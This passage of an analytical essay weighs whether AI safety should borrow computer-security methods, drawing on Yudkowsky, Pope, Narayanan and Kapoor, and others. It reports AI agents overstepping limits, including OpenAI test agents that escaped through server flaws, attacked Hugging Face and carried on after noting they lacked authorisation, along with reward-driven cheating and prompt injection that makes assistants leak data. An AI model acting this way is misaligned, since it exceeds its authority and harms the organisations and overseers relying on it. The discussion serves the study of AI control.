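Good figures on adoption are scarce. NIST said in a January request for information (Federal Register, 2026) that organisations had begun to protect their agents with measures such as least privilege, but it didn't say what share had done so. In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum surveyed 933 people who make cybersecurity decisions, and 55.9% said their organisation had policies on AI use but lacked the technical means to detect or contain a compromised agent operating at machine speed (Montenegro, 2026, *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*).

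The other 44.1% may include organisations with no policy at all, so this doesn't show that they could contain one. Futurum didn't weight the answers to make them representative of organisations in general. It also works for many technology vendors, some of which sell tools to close the gap, as Montenegro's disclosure acknowledges. The survey is therefore weak evidence of the exact share, though it suggests that written policies are more common than working controls.

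### Whether the controls reduce incidents

Direct evidence is even scarcer. In OpenAI's preliminary test on ExploitGym, its own safeguards sharply reduced break-ins, but the test doesn't show whether an inventory or an approval step would prevent losses at a wholesaler. The six agencies themselves say that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

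The evidence for basic security in general is stronger. According to techUK, the NCSC's annual review found that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, and concluded that fixing these is the most effective way to reduce incidents. In the real attacks the agency saw, AI did not enable any new type of attack. This supports measures such as using strong logins and patching software promptly. But the review is based on incidents that happened, so it can't show how many attacks these measures prevented elsewhere. It also contains little about agents that exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement.

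Because proving a system safe is so hard, Montenegro expects organisations to shift towards controls they can check, such as patching and dividing a network into separate parts.

The wholesale company can check several of the purchasing assistant's controls by trying to open the salary files with the assistant's credentials, trying to reach a website that isn't on the allowlist, and timing a shutdown. It is harder to test whether the company's AI reviewer will notice a new kind of fraud. Passing these checks shows that a control works as designed, but not that it reduces losses.

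Better evidence would require counts of both incidents and agent tasks, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks would be far worse than ten in 10 million. Both counts are hard to get. Between July and October 2026, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action in training or testing, according to the Mitiga article, which estimates that the true total is probably more than 80. Companies that only use agents have less monitoring than these developers and fewer reasons to publish what they find.

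## Does treating AI safety as security leave anything out?

Least privilege, sandboxes, decoys and incident plans all come from computer security, and companies now rely on them to keep AI agents safe. Some people draw a bigger conclusion, that AI safety as a whole should work the way security does. Their argument has four steps:

1. Capable AI systems will meet people who want to misuse or hijack them, or will themselves search for ways round their limits.
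2. In both cases something is looking for the rare conditions in which safeguards fail, so tests on typical cases make a system look safer than it is.
3. Security has methods for dealing with worst cases, and institutions with long practice in using them.
4. AI safety should therefore adopt those methods and institutions.

The events of 2026 are good evidence for the first step. Most objections are about whether security methods work on AI models and whether they cover every harm that matters.

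### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the second step in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist published by MIRI, an institute he co-founded that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find a bad one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, but an attacker who understands the program may find it directly.

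The philanthropist concludes that the difficulty lies in having a clever opponent. The expert disagrees and attributes it to optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes, whether or not anyone intends harm. The argument therefore also applies to AI systems that nobody is attacking. Training selects for whatever earns a reward, and an agent stuck on a task may try one route after another until something works.

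Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from a deeper skill. An ordinarily paranoid programmer protects a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. But an attacker who can read the password file can probably read the key too, so hiding more keys adds little protection. The deeper skill is to stop relying on the file staying secret. The program can store only a hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. It can still check logins, but a thief who copies the file learns only the passwords that are easy to guess.

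He recommends that an AI system stop and wait for approval whenever it gains a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing in time. He also argues that developers should never build an AI that searches for ways to hurt people and then rely on barriers to make the search fail.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) make a more recent case for security methods in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before deployment are still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

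Good security teams work like this, but the approach falls short of Yudkowsky's standard because monitoring helps only if someone responds. OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

### Faults without a line of code

A programmer who finds a missing permission check can say exactly what was wrong, write a fix that may need only one line, test it and send it to everyone who runs the program. A language model's tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email can't be traced to a line of code. The model learned this tendency in training, and it depends on billions of parameters that also produce the rest of the model's behaviour. More training can make the tendency weaker, but it can't prove that the tendency is gone, and it may change other behaviour too. Microsoft could stop the EchoLeak attack on Copilot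 only because the attack also relied on flaws in ordinary software.

Supporters of the security framing can answer that security has always had to deal with people, who can't be patched. Employees fall for fraudulent emails and sometimes take bribes. Companies train them, but also limit what each one can access, require two people to approve a large payment, and keep records.

Models are better compared to staff than to software, but they differ from staff in important ways. If two employees each wrongly approve one in 100 fraudulent payments, and their mistakes are independent, they will both approve the same one only once in 10,000. Copies of one model may share their mistakes, so they could both approve the same payment more often. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can also deter employees from dishonesty, but nobody knows whether anything comparable would deter a model.

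### What containment can't do

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach but doesn't change what it tries to do, so the danger returns when someone loosens the limits to let the agent do useful work. Even a perfectly isolated model has to produce something, such as code, that people use elsewhere. If the model has put a flaw in that code, the sandbox won't stop the flaw from getting out.

Sandboxes are also software, and the newest models are very good at finding software flaws, so a sandbox that contains one generation of models may not contain the next. OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws in a shared server, and GPT-6 Cyber later found hundreds of serious flaws in Linux.

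Yudkowsky's rule against harmful searches comes from the security tradition, and it is an objection to containment. Anyone who cites the security mindset to support containment alone has adopted only the easier part of it. Yudkowsky describes a better option, which is to give the model good aims, but nobody yet has a way to do that as dependable as hashing, which removes the need to keep a password file secret.

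*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) separates the two goals because alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas some limits on a model should hold even when a user tries hard to get round them. Developers can impose such limits by controlling the training data, altering the trained model, and filtering its inputs, outputs and actions after release. The paper recommends combining these methods because each fails in a different way. That is reasonable as long as the failures really are different. Yudkowsky's expert warns about a designer who applies twenty amateur codes in sequence, only for a professional to break them all in an afternoon.

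### Whether training has an adversary

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that intuitions from security transfer badly to machine learning. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he points out that models tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or give it new skills by adding together the weight changes from separate training runs. But adding a password's "salt" (extra random data) after hashing instead of before makes the salt almost useless.

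Pope's main argument is that computer security has to deal with attackers who adapt, and training a model doesn't. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer system will soon block almost none, because attackers find ways round it. But a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time would keep working, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do attack models after release, but Pope notes that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. He also thinks it is unreasonable to expect perfect resistance, since enough pain or exhaustion could make even a very moral person act badly. In his view, a model only needs to avoid situations that would corrupt it, as people do.

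Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He wants developers to avoid creating one, so that the central problem stays non-adversarial. Yudkowsky has the same goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

Pope is right that gradient descent isn't plotting against anyone, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only selection, and training selects strongly. If cheating earns a reward more easily than doing the task, training will favour cheating, as it did with OpenAI's agents. Pope's argument is strongest when the reward measures what the developer wants, and developers evidently don't yet have such rewards for long, difficult tasks.

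His 99% would be a great achievement, but how safe it is depends on how many models developers train. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one of 50 models does is about 39%.

### Losses nobody can recover

Ordinary security doesn't try to stop every attack. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, suggests that companies are sensible to tolerate some fraud because the losses are a tiny part of their costs. They take some precautions, but not the elaborate ones their security experts want. The commenter adds that if the experts' standards were necessary, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

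Security teams also learn from breaches, and web developers took SQL injection seriously only after a decade of them. This works when victims survive and can improve their defences, but the most serious AI risks, such as a permanent loss of human control, may leave no chance to try again. A company can lose 0.1% of its revenue to fraud every year and carry on, but a 0.1% yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe adds up to about 5% over 50 years.

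In some areas of security, however, no loss is acceptable. No government tolerates the theft of a certain number of nuclear weapons each year. AI developers could apply this stricter standard to systems that could do irreversible harm, although it would be far too expensive for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The incidents of 2026 were recoverable, and developers learned a good deal from them, but that is no evidence that the next one will be as mild.

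### Harms with no intruder

Many harms from AI involve no attack. A lending model may wrongly turn down people from one district more often than people from other districts. Lawyers have cited court cases that ChatGPT invented, which Qi and colleagues give as an example of overreliance. An employer may replace junior staff with an agent that works as advertised. Ministries, banks and newspapers may hand more decisions to AI because it does the job well, until people have little influence over their own institutions, even though no system exceeded its authority.

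Thinking like an attacker does little to find or prevent these harms. An organisation that concentrates on determined attackers may even neglect cheap measures that prevent accidents, because an attacker could bypass them. Lin and colleagues add that training a model hard against attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Organisations also sometimes focus on safety and neglect security. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model and only five of "security".

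The British government left bias out of the remit of its renamed AI Security Institute. The case against this is that few other public bodies have the institute's expertise and access to unreleased models, and it would not be using them on harms that already affect ordinary people. Kyle, then technology secretary, defended the remit by saying that other programmes in his department covered bias.

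Dividing the work is reasonable if somebody does the other part. MINT Lab's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) reports that, after a reshuffle in July 2026, the government had not announced where the institute or its own online-safety functions would go. Work on bias may be continuing, but Kyle's assurance was about a department whose responsibilities the government has since been moving elsewhere.

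### Secrecy and privileged access

Treating something as a security problem also affects who may know about it. There are good reasons to keep an unrepaired flaw secret and to restrict a dangerous tool, but a company or government can use the same reasons to avoid scrutiny. In the 1990s, the US government argued that strong encryption threatened national security and wanted built-in access for its agencies. Cryptographers replied that criminals and foreign spies could exploit the same access, making everyone's messages less secure.

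Restrictions kept Hugging Face from using American frontier models to investigate a break-in at the company. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

Security also has a tradition of openness, which partly answers the objection about secrecy. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because they trust a design more after many experts have tried to break it. If AI developers followed the disclosure deadlines common for software flaws, they could withhold the details of a working attack for a fixed time, but they would still have to disclose how their models had behaved. Intelligence agencies are much more secretive, so the objection is stronger when governments take them as the model for AI.

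### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour many security measures but doubt that developers can build safety into a model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of a phishing email, which may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

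Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They think people can misuse any model, so testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do rather than whether misuse is possible. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, expressed a similar view more bluntly after the 2026 incidents, saying "we built the software layer of civilization on spaghetti code loaded with zero days", as quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

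Models could judge requests better if they knew more about their users, but Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this would violate the principle of least privilege and expose personal data to theft. They also extend their argument from misuse to misalignment, since well-defended systems would resist both criminals and misaligned AI. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

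O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Gray Swan's later prompt injection tests support his view, because the gap between the best and worst results was so large that it must come mostly from the models. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that their argument was weaker for prompt injection than for misuse. Their 2024 view that open-weight models added little cyber risk now looks weaker, since Kimi K3 has completed a 32-step simulated attack.

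Others object to treating AI like any other product. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that progress on alignment is urgent because superintelligent AI would bring such large changes. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many policy proposals ignore the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Checks on finished products can miss incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from a developer's own test rather than from a product anyone had bought.

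That intrusion partly supports each side. The downstream victim noticed the attack first, and OpenAI's standard commercial set-up made such break-ins much rarer in later tests, which suggests that a model's surroundings matter a lot. But OpenAI resumed testing after earlier warnings, which the owners of the paperclip robot would not have done.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself "upstream" and work on its context of use "downstream". Traditional safety engineers work downstream, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. AI needs both kinds of work because different parties control the model and its use. A hospital can't retrain a closed model, and the developer can't decide which of the hospital's records the model may open.

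### Three hard cases

The security framing works best for a hijacked agent. When an outsider's email makes the wholesale company's assistant send out the salary spreadsheet, there is an adversary, an asset and a vulnerability. The framing explains why a 1% failure rate is too high, and why the company should have kept the assistant away from salaries. It is less useful for understanding why the model obeyed the email, or how to train a model that wouldn't.

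Treating AI safety as security only partly explains what happens when an agent cheats unprompted. Familiar security failures account for much of how OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, took the case as a reason for all companies to rethink how they secure agents. But those failures don't explain why agents carried on after writing that they lacked authorisation. To explain that, investigators have to look at what training rewarded. Shutting out a human intruder might solve the problem, but a company that shuts out an agent still wants the work done and may start another copy with the same disposition.

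Treating AI safety as security explains almost nothing about a biased hiring tool. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications and passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. Nobody broke in, every permission was correct, and each rejection might look reasonable on its own. A security team could help only if there had been an attack, such as someone tampering with the training data or applicants hiding instructions to the tool in their CVs.

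To find this bias, the employer needs the average-case testing that proponents of the security framing warn against, and enough applicants to test the tool on. With 20 men and 20 women, the same rates would give six passes against four, a difference that could easily be chance. The employer also has to decide which differences are unfair, how rejected applicants can appeal, and whether to use such a tool at all. Security helps a little, because an auditor can count the rejections only if the employer has kept reliable logs.
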